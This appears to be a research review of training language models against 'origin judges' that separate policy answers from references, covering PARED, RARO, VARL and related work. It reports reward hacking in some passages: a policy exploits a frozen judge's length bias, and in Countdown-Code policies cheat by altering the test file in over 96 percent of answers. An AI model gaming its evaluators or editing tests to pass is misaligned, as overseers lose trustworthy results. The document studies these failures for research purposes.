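A judge can be good at telling two sources apart but unable to pick the better of two answers from the same source. Wiliński and colleagues tested both abilities with the same judge. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, its length, and the shares of five topics in its wording. The judge is a simple classifier that weighs these numbers, their squares and their products. In the main experiments, the reference answers came from GPT-5.1, which was asked to write for either adults or children.

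They measured how well the judge separated the reference answers from those of a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B. When one answer is drawn at random from each source, the judge scores the reference higher 83.3 percent of the time for adults and 91.0 percent for children. (This measure is the AUC, and guessing would give 50 percent.) They then had the smaller model write 16 answers to each question and let the judge pick one. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the judge's pick to another of the 16 chosen at random in 58.2 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

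So the judge's scores were related to quality, but only weakly. If scores and quality follow bell curves and Gemini's verdicts are reliable, a correlation of about 0.16 between score and quality would be enough for the judge's choices to win 58.2 percent of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers may have been too similar for any judge's choice among them to make much difference. But this judge also had an advantage most origin judges lack, because two of its eight numbers were already ratings of quality.

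Another of their tests suggests that the judge relied partly on who had written the answers. They compared the answers GPT-5.1 gave when told to write for adults or children with the answers it gave without those instructions. With the same model on both sides, the AUC was 67.6 percent, compared with 87.5 percent in the original comparison when they pooled the two audiences. Some of this drop may instead be because GPT-5.1's ordinary answers are closer to the references in quality.

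### Better answers that are less like the references

PARED also improved policies already trained on the references by supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a 79.0 percent win rate against its original version, and adding PARED raised the win rate to 85.8 percent. Training the fine-tuned model directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings instead lowered it to 73.8 percent. The judge had apparently learned from the references how to balance the ratings against each other and against length and topic.

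With Google's Gemma 3-4B as the policy, the order reversed, and direct training on the ratings after fine-tuning reached 75.9 percent while PARED reached 61.8 percent. A judge trained on references is evidently not always better than a simple average of two quality ratings.

The fine-tuned Qwen model's improvement didn't come from closer imitation either. At the start of the PARED stage, the judge could barely tell the model's answers from the references, with an AUC of 52.2 percent. By the last measurement, a separate measure of the distance between the two sets of answers, based on the same eight numbers, had grown from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The model had moved slightly away from the references, while Gemini rated its answers more highly. It may have learned something about quality that exact matching would have missed, or it may have learned Gemini's preferences. The experiment can't distinguish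 between these explanations because only Gemini rated the answers.

### Retraining and the length shortcut

Wiliński and colleagues also compared a frozen judge with one they kept retraining, using the same eight numbers for both. This comparison isolates the effect of retraining much better than the one with Haiku. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, with and without length among the numbers the judge receives.

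| Starting point | Length included? | Frozen judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | yes | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | yes | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Original model | no | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | no | 83.7 | 84.6 |

The large difference in the second row arose because the fine-tuned policy exploited the frozen judge's tendency to give longer answers higher scores. The policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the references averaged 532. By the end, the judge's AUC was 7.6 percent, meaning it scored the policy's answer above the reference in more than nine out of ten pairs. With retraining, the average length rose only to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 54 percent.

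When the researchers removed length from the judge's inputs, retraining hardly mattered, so its main benefit in this experiment was to stop the policy from exploiting a flaw that someone could also have fixed by hand. That is useful, because nobody can list every such flaw in advance. But it only weakly supports the curriculum argument, according to which a retrained judge should keep teaching the policy things that a frozen one doesn't. This isn't quite a fair test, though, because a judge that receives only seven or eight numbers has few deeper differences to find.

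Length can also explain gains that seem to come from something deeper. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a policy partly for resembling a stronger model's answers, using a frozen judge based on POLAR, a model that estimates whether two answers come from the same policy. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 88.5 on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. Two rules that considered only length did about as well in place of the judge, scoring 88.2 and 89.7, though *AAPA* notes that length alone didn't consistently reproduce the judge's results on other benchmarks.

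Qian and colleagues also found that the judge's score worked best when it had only a small influence on the reward. When they added the raw score directly to a verifiable reward, a smaller model's average on two instruction-following benchmarks fell from 76.3 to 68.5. When they transformed the score and added it as a separate term with a small weight, the average rose to 78.9 instead. Resembling good answers and following instructions were evidently different goals, and a policy could improve at one while getting worse at the other.

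### What a limited judge leaves free

The equilibrium proof assumes a judge that can detect any difference. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) considered a judge that is a neural network with p parameters. They showed that some distribution with only about p/ε² different items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is one that no such judge can separate from the reference distribution by more than a small margin ε. With a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred million items. Showing the judge more references doesn't help, because the limit comes from the judge's size.

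Arora and colleagues also prove that the contest can come very close to an equilibrium in which the judge outputs 1/2 for everything, if the generator combines a moderate number of smaller generators that can each produce nearly any single item. The combined generator's output may still be far from the reference distribution by ordinary measures. They remark that such output could also look realistic to people if human vision works somewhat like a moderately sized network.

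Judges for language models have billions of parameters, so this limit on variety may not matter much for them. The kinds of difference they can detect matter more, since a weak judge can rate two distributions as close when they aren't, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. But making the judge more flexible can weaken the guarantee that results on a sample hold for the whole distribution. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a class of judges can detect every difference if combinations of its members can approximate any bounded continuous function, but the guarantee requires the class to be small.

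Wiliński and colleagues can state exactly what the judge in PARED tests, which is whether the policy and the references have the same averages on 44 quantities: eight numbers, their squares and the product of each pair. The judge can do no better than guess if and only if all 44 averages match, and the policy then has nothing more to gain, whatever else is true of its answers. A false claim matters only if it changes one of those averages, for example by lowering the helpfulness rating.

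In general, the policy's average quality has to equal the references' only if the judge can detect differences in quality. In the four-answer example, people write answers of quality 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the judge can't tell quality 0 from 1, or 2 from the superhuman 3, it can only check that the policy gives answers from the lower pair 80 percent of the time and from the upper pair 20 percent. All the policies in the table pass this check.

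| Policy | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible mean | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| From the main start | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Same as the references | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| From the alternative start | 0.133 | 0.667 | 0.114 | 0.086 | 1.15 |
| Highest possible mean | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.40 |

The rows for the two starting policies assume that training changes how often the policy uses each pair but not the proportions within it, since the judge gives both answers in a pair the same score. The alternative start, whose mean quality was 1.95, still loses much of its advantage, but it ends up better than the references and still uses the superhuman answer. The main start settles at a lower quality than the references.

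The policy can therefore exceed human quality in ways the judge doesn't detect, but the judge doesn't reward it for doing so. That needs another training signal, such as a verifiable reward or a judge trained on quality labels. The policy can also make errors the judge doesn't detect, or exploit flaws in the other training signal in ways the judge doesn't detect.

The finding that larger judges are better may not apply to a policy that is already better than its references. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, the policies started out worse than their references, so a judge that detected more differences could improve them more. If the policy is already better, such a judge would also detect more of the policy's advantages, and training would remove them.

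### A test with deliberately wrong references

To find out whether an origin judge learns quality or only the characteristics of the references, researchers would need references that a policy can surpass. Multiplication would be an easy place to start. They could replace a fifth of the reference products with wrong ones, using the kinds of mistake the policy makes so that the mistakes don't reveal their source. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so the judge would never need to see the same problem twice and couldn't succeed by memorising. Its instructions would have to avoid mentioning exact products.

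They would then use a verifiable reward to push the policy past 80 percent accuracy, keep retraining the judge on origin labels, and record its average scores for correct and wrong answers. If the judge has learned only origin, the gap between those averages should close when the policy reaches 80 percent and then reverse. At 90 percent, correct answers should score about 0.47 and wrong ones 0.67. If the judge still scores correct answers higher, it has learned something about correctness that its labels no longer support. They would also train a second policy on the judge's scores alone, to see whether that knowledge is enough to get the policy past 80 percent.

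Written advice or research plans would need human raters. Experts could compare pairs of answers from the same version of the policy, matched for length and format, without seeing the judge's scores. How often the judge agreed with them would measure how well it assesses quality, separately from how well it recognises an author. Repeating this during training would show whether the judge moves on to deeper differences, as the curriculum argument predicts. The experts could also improve some of the human answers while keeping each writer's style. A judge that had learned to assess quality should score the improved versions above the originals, even though the originals are in its reference set.

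## Have policies trained this way produced better answers than their references?

A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer beats the reference, counting a tie as half a win. A perfect imitator would have a win rate of exactly 50 percent, called parity, because its answers come from the same distribution as the references. A win rate clearly above parity means that the policy's answers are better than its references, and one clearly below means that they are still worse.

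### What would count as better

The person or model comparing the answers shouldn't know which ones came from the policy. It also shouldn't be the judge from training, because the policy was trained to score well with that judge. The evaluator should choose the better answer, not guess which one a person wrote. A chess program that beats every grandmaster might be recognizable to anyone who had studied its games, but its moves would still be better than the grandmasters'. A fooling rate near 50 percent, such as the 55 percent that Bou and colleagues measured when people read grant abstracts, is therefore evidence of good imitation, not of higher quality.

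The references must leave room for improvement. For example, no policy can beat a list of correct products. The sample must also be large enough to distinguish improvement from chance. In about 19 of 20 tests with 200 comparisons each, a policy that imitated its references perfectly would have a win rate between 43 and 57 percent, so a win rate of 54 percent would be weak evidence of improvement.

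Even a high win rate can mislead, because it doesn't measure how much better or worse each answer is. A policy that gave slightly better medical advice than doctors nine times out of ten and dangerous advice the tenth time would win 90 percent of comparisons. Researchers can credit a gain to the origin judge only if they trained the policy on that judge's scores alone. Otherwise, the gain might come from another signal.

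### A judge that may call a tie

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov train models to reason without a checking program. Their method is called RARO, short for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. The policy writes out its reasoning z before it gives an answer y, but the references contain only answers. The probability that the policy gives a reference answer is therefore a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it:

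π(y | x) = Σ π(z, y | x).

Supervised fine-tuning would directly raise the probability of the reference answers, but computing that probability means summing over far too many possible lines of reasoning. The researchers instead derive a reward whose best policy makes the reference answers as probable as possible. On average, the reference answers are most probable when the policy's distribution of answers matches that of the reference answers, so RARO's objective is imitation from the start.

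The first version of their judge saw one answer at a time and decided whether it came from the expert or the policy. They point out that, once the policy is optimal, this judge "effectively degenerates to random guessing" and gives the policy noisy, uninformative feedback. To fix this, they show the judge a reference answer and a policy answer together and let it call a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the judge gets a reward of 1 for picking the reference, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. The policy gets 1 if the judge picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. One language model serves as both policy and judge, and the judge also reasons in writing before it decides.

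The tie option mostly removes noise. Without it, a judge facing a perfect imitator has to guess, so each of the policy's answers gets a random reward of 0 or 1, and training reinforces the lucky ones. With it, an ideal judge calls a tie whenever it is less than 55 percent sure, so a perfect imitator always ties and gets 0.6 for every answer. The rewards still don't favour any answer over another, but training no longer reinforces answers at random.

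The option also widens the resting point slightly. In the four-answer example, people give answers of quality 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The judge can't reach 55 percent confidence on any pair of these answers as long as the ratios ρ/π for any two of them differ by a factor of no more than 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The policy could therefore settle at any mean quality between about 0.96 and 1.04, compared with 1.0 for the references. It could just as easily end up slightly worse as slightly better. The superhuman answer still earns nothing, because the judge is certain where it came from. (For poetry, the researchers paid the judge only 0.5 for a tie, which removes even this leeway.)

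The judge is instructed to pick the correct answer or the better poem, but its reward depends on whether it picks the reference. A general language model that follows these instructions probably starts by comparing quality, so a policy might briefly get more reward by writing something better than the reference. But the judge gets a reward of 0 each time it picks the policy's answer, so training would teach it to pick the reference instead.

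### Old answers in the comparison

RARO's store of past answers could also move the resting point further. The store holds everything the policy has written during training, and half of the judge's comparisons use answers from it. The researchers added it because the policy had learned to cycle through tricks that the judge no longer detected. If the policy's early answers were worse than the references, the store also provides counterexamples, which can push a policy beyond its references.

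Suppose the store holds equal numbers of answers from the current policy and from the example's starting policy, whose mean quality is 0.65. A quarter of the answers that the judge learns to mark down then come from the starting policy. Under the formula for counterexamples, the resting policy gives the three human answers probabilities of about 0.097, 0.657 and 0.247, for a mean quality of 1.15. Damani and colleagues also keep a random sample of earlier answers for their judge, so the same could happen there. In theory, policies trained by either method might exceed the average quality of their references, though not the quality of the best reference answer.

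### Arithmetic, mathematics and poems

The researchers tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the policy combines four whole numbers to make 24. In DeepMath, it solves problems from a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. In the third task, it writes a poem to a short prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and the percentage of wins against the reference poem for the third.

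| Policy | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7 | 66.2 | not available |
| References | 100 | 100 | 50 |

On Countdown, RARO did far better than supervised fine-tuning and came close to training with a verifier. Its policy learned to try combinations, reject them and start again. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. Doubling the reasoning limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised accuracy to 61.3 percent, although the policy had trained with the lower limit.

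Neither mathematical task can show a policy surpassing its references, because the references are correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and the researchers discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve. DeepMath comes with established answers. These results show only how close the policy came to the quality of its references.

To see which parts of RARO mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

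| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.3 |
| Without the tie option | 38.6 |
| Judge sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Judge doesn't reason in writing | 35.9 |
| Without the store of old answers | 35.4 |
| Separate models for judge and policy | 39.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point loss from removing the tie option could be chance. The losses from removing the judge's reasoning or the store are more convincing. A judge that didn't reason ended up calling every comparison a tie. Without the store, the judge's rewards swung wildly after about 300 steps, and it also ended up calling only ties. Both failures concern the stability of training, which fits the calculation that ties hardly affect where training ends.

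In the complete method, the judge called a tie about 70 percent of the time. If the training problems were about as hard as the test problems, on which the small policy was right 41 percent of the time, the judge must have called ties on at least half of the wrong answers. Each of those wrong answers earned the policy 0.6, the same as a correct answer that tied. This may be part of why RARO fell short of the verifier on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

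### One poem in four

Poetry is a better test because a poem can always be improved on. The references were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each, the policy wrote its own poem from the prompt, and GPT-5 picked the better of the two poems. GPT-5 had no part in the policy's rewards, so the evaluation was independent of the training judge.

The policy's win rate grew with its size, from 7.8 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 17.2 percent at 3 billion and 25.0 percent at 7 billion. A perfect imitator would almost never score as low as 25 percent on a test of 256 poems.

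The comparison probably favoured the human poems somewhat. GPT-5 based each prompt on the reference poem, so the reference matched the prompt closely, and GPT-5 considered how well each poem followed the prompt when judging it. It may also have recognised some published poems, in which case the judging wasn't entirely blind. These advantages might explain some of the gap, but nothing in the results suggests that the policy's poems were better.

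To test whether the trained judge could recognise good answers, the researchers also had the policy write several answers to each question and had the judge choose among them in a knockout tournament, with four verdicts per match. With 16 answers per problem, the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent, but its win rate in poetry stayed at 25.0 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model's poetry win rate rose from 17.2 to 21.9 percent, though each figure is uncertain by about 2.5 points. The judge could evidently pick out better mathematical answers, which it could check by working through the problem, but it had learned little about what makes one of the policy's poems better than another, at least by GPT-5's standard.

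### A verifier multiplied by an origin judge

Damani and colleagues add a second signal. In their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), an answer's reward is the verifier's result, 0 or 1, times the origin judge's probability that a person wrote it. An answer that fails the check earns nothing, however human it looks. The average reward is a product of two factors:

average reward = α · A.

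Here α is the pass rate, and A is the judge's average score for the answers that pass. Against the best possible judge, A equals 1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between the policy's passing answers and the references. Δ lies between 0 and 2, so A is at most 1/2, which it reaches when the passing answers match the references.

Multiplying the judge's score by the verifier's allows a policy to surpass its references in whatever the verifier checks. If 80 percent of the references are correct, training with an origin judge alone would pull a more accurate policy back to 80 percent. With the product, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever score the judge gives it, so the policy is not rewarded for making mistakes.

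The origin judge still limits the policy on everything the verifier doesn't check. It can also lead the policy to pass the verifier less often. A conventional story that passes 30 percent of the time and scores 0.5 with the judge gets an average reward of 0.15. A more original story that passes 90 percent of the time but scores 0.1 gets 0.09, so the policy learns to write the conventional one.

The researchers tried VARL on three tasks. For each task, the table shows the result that can be compared with the references and what happened when the policy trained on the origin judge's scores alone.

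| Task and measure | Before and after VARL | Level of the references | Origin judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, programs that pass all tests | 50% to 65% | presumably close to 100% | no improvement |
| Stories, wins against human stories | 2% to 22% | 50% | slight improvement |
| Countdown-Code, puzzles really solved | 20% to 60% | at most 90% | no meaningful improvement |

### Bug fixes that look human

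For bug fixing, the references were 22,000 corrections that people had made to faulty programs from programming contests. In one program, the programmer had assigned the result of a Python sort command to a variable, although the command returns nothing, and had used the wrong symbol for powers. The policy trained by supervised fine-tuning corrected the symbol but missed the sorting mistake. A policy trained only on the verifiable reward rewrote the whole program and got it wrong. VARL's policy corrected both mistakes and left the rest of the program unchanged.

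VARL was about as accurate as training with the verifier alone, so the gain from 50 to 65 percent apparently came from the verifier. The origin judge kept the corrections short, like human ones. By itself, it taught the policy to make small edits but not correct ones. Bou and colleagues were more successful at teaching correctness with an origin judge, but their tasks had much shorter answers, and their best results came from judges larger than the policy. The judge for bug fixing was the same size as the policy and had to assess a whole program without reasoning in writing.

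### Stories that readers on Reddit liked

The references for story writing were 25,000 highly rated responses to writing prompts on Reddit. No program can check a story, so the "verifier" was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged whether the policy's story was better than the human one. VARL therefore combined a frozen quality judge with an origin judge that kept learning. The origin judge read short descriptions, written by Gemini, of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When the researchers gave it the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down.

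The evaluation used GPT-5.5 as the judge, with different instructions from those used in training, so its result is much more credible than one from the training judge. VARL's policy won 22 percent of comparisons. A policy trained on Gemini's verdicts alone did slightly better, so the origin judge didn't raise quality by this measure, though it did preserve variety. More than half of the stories from the policy trained without the origin judge had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. About 30 percent of that policy's stories were overwritten, while stories from the other methods almost never were.

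The theory's limit at parity can't explain why these policies stopped at about 22 percent, because the policy trained without an origin judge had no such limit and still didn't reach 50 percent. A model with 8 billion parameters may not write well enough, or Gemini's verdicts may have predicted GPT-5.5's preferences poorly. Either way, the experiment doesn't test what happens to a policy that can beat its references.

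### Fewer cheats than in the references

In Countdown-Code, the policy can cheat by altering the file that tests its solution. The verifier in this experiment ran whichever test file the policy returned, so it rewarded cheating. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the references and cheated in 10 percent of them.

Policies trained on this verifier after supervised fine-tuning cheated in more than 96 percent of their answers, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, the cheating rate rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1 percent. The VARL policy was better than its references in this one respect, even though the verifier encouraged cheating and a tenth of the references were examples of it.

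An ideal origin judge wouldn't have produced this result. If 60 percent of the policy's answers are honest solutions and 1 percent are cheats, cheats make up less than 2 percent of the answers that pass, compared with 10 percent of the references. The ideal judge would score a cheat at about 0.86 and an honest solution at about 0.48, which would push the policy back towards cheating. The actual judge may have distinguished the policy's cheats from o4-mini's. Or the policy may have become so unlikely to cheat that training had few chances to reinforce cheating again. The low rate of cheating may also have been temporary, since training lasted for only one pass through 15,000 puzzles, or about 117 steps.

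VARL's policy hardly cheated, but neither did the other policies trained without the verifier. VARL's policy was more honest than its references but solved only 60 percent of the puzzles, compared with 90 percent for the references if all the honest ones were correct.

Damani and colleagues write in their introduction that VARL in some cases yields "human-like policies with superhuman performance". Their main results don't support this. The stories lost to human ones nearly four times out of five, and about a third of the bug fixes failed tests that the human corrections presumably pass. The references for the puzzles came from another model, not from people.

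### How the studies compare

The table adds three studies that trained on similar labels but measured success in other ways.

| Study | References | Training signal | Main result | Compared with the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Escaping the Verifier* | Published poems | Origin judge alone | Wins 25.0% | Below parity |
| Damani and colleagues | Popular Reddit stories | Frozen quality judge times origin judge | Wins 22% | Below parity |
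| Bou and colleagues | Real grant abstracts | Origin judge alone | Fools people 55% of the time | About equal in appearance, quality not compared |
| *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* | GPT-5-Chat's answers | Origin judge, after direct imitation | Scores up to 1.7 points higher | Slightly ahead on a coarse measure |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1's answers | Origin judge that also sees quality ratings | Wins 85.8% against its original version | A different comparison |
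| Chen and colleagues | Older chatbot dialogues | Self-play with origin labels | Averages 63.16 on benchmarks | A different comparison |

The student model in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* comes closest to surpassing its references in overall quality. It has a small lead over GPT-5-Chat, which wrote those references, but the researchers used GPT-4o's scores both to select the student and to evaluate it. People would need to compare the two models' answers blind before this lead could count as evidence that the student had surpassed its references.

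### Approaching parity from above

The policies in *Escaping the Verifier* and in the story experiment started out much worse than their references, so they could have improved whether the origin judge trained them toward quality or only toward imitation. A decisive experiment would start with a policy that is already better than its references, because the two kinds of judge would affect it differently.

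The researchers could ask people to answer requests for advice in 20 minutes and use those answers as references. The same people would then spend a week improving some of them. If independent raters usually preferred the improved versions, that would show that answers better than the references are possible and that raters can recognise them.

Next, the researchers would prepare two versions of one model. The first would win about 30 percent of comparisons with the 20-minute answers, and they would train the second on ratings until it won about 70 percent. They would then train each version only on the scores of a new origin judge, with no KL penalty and no store of old answers, until the judge's accuracy settled near 50 percent.

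Raters who took no part in the training would compare the final policies' answers with the references. The policies should sample their answers at a temperature of 1, since a lower temperature can improve answers by itself. The researchers should decide in advance which version of each policy to use as the final one, instead of picking the one with the best score. About 800 comparisons for each policy would usually be enough to distinguish a true win rate of 55 percent from 50 percent.

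If the equilibrium argument holds in practice, both policies should end near 50 percent, so the better one would lose the advantage it gained from ratings. If the weaker policy stopped at 45 percent and the better one at 60, the judge probably failed to detect some differences in quality and left them in place. But if the weaker policy rose to 60 percent, the origin judge alone would have made its answers better than its references, which is the result these studies lack.

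A third run could start from the weaker policy and keep its early answers in the judge's training data. If only that run finished above parity, keeping those early answers would be the likely cause.
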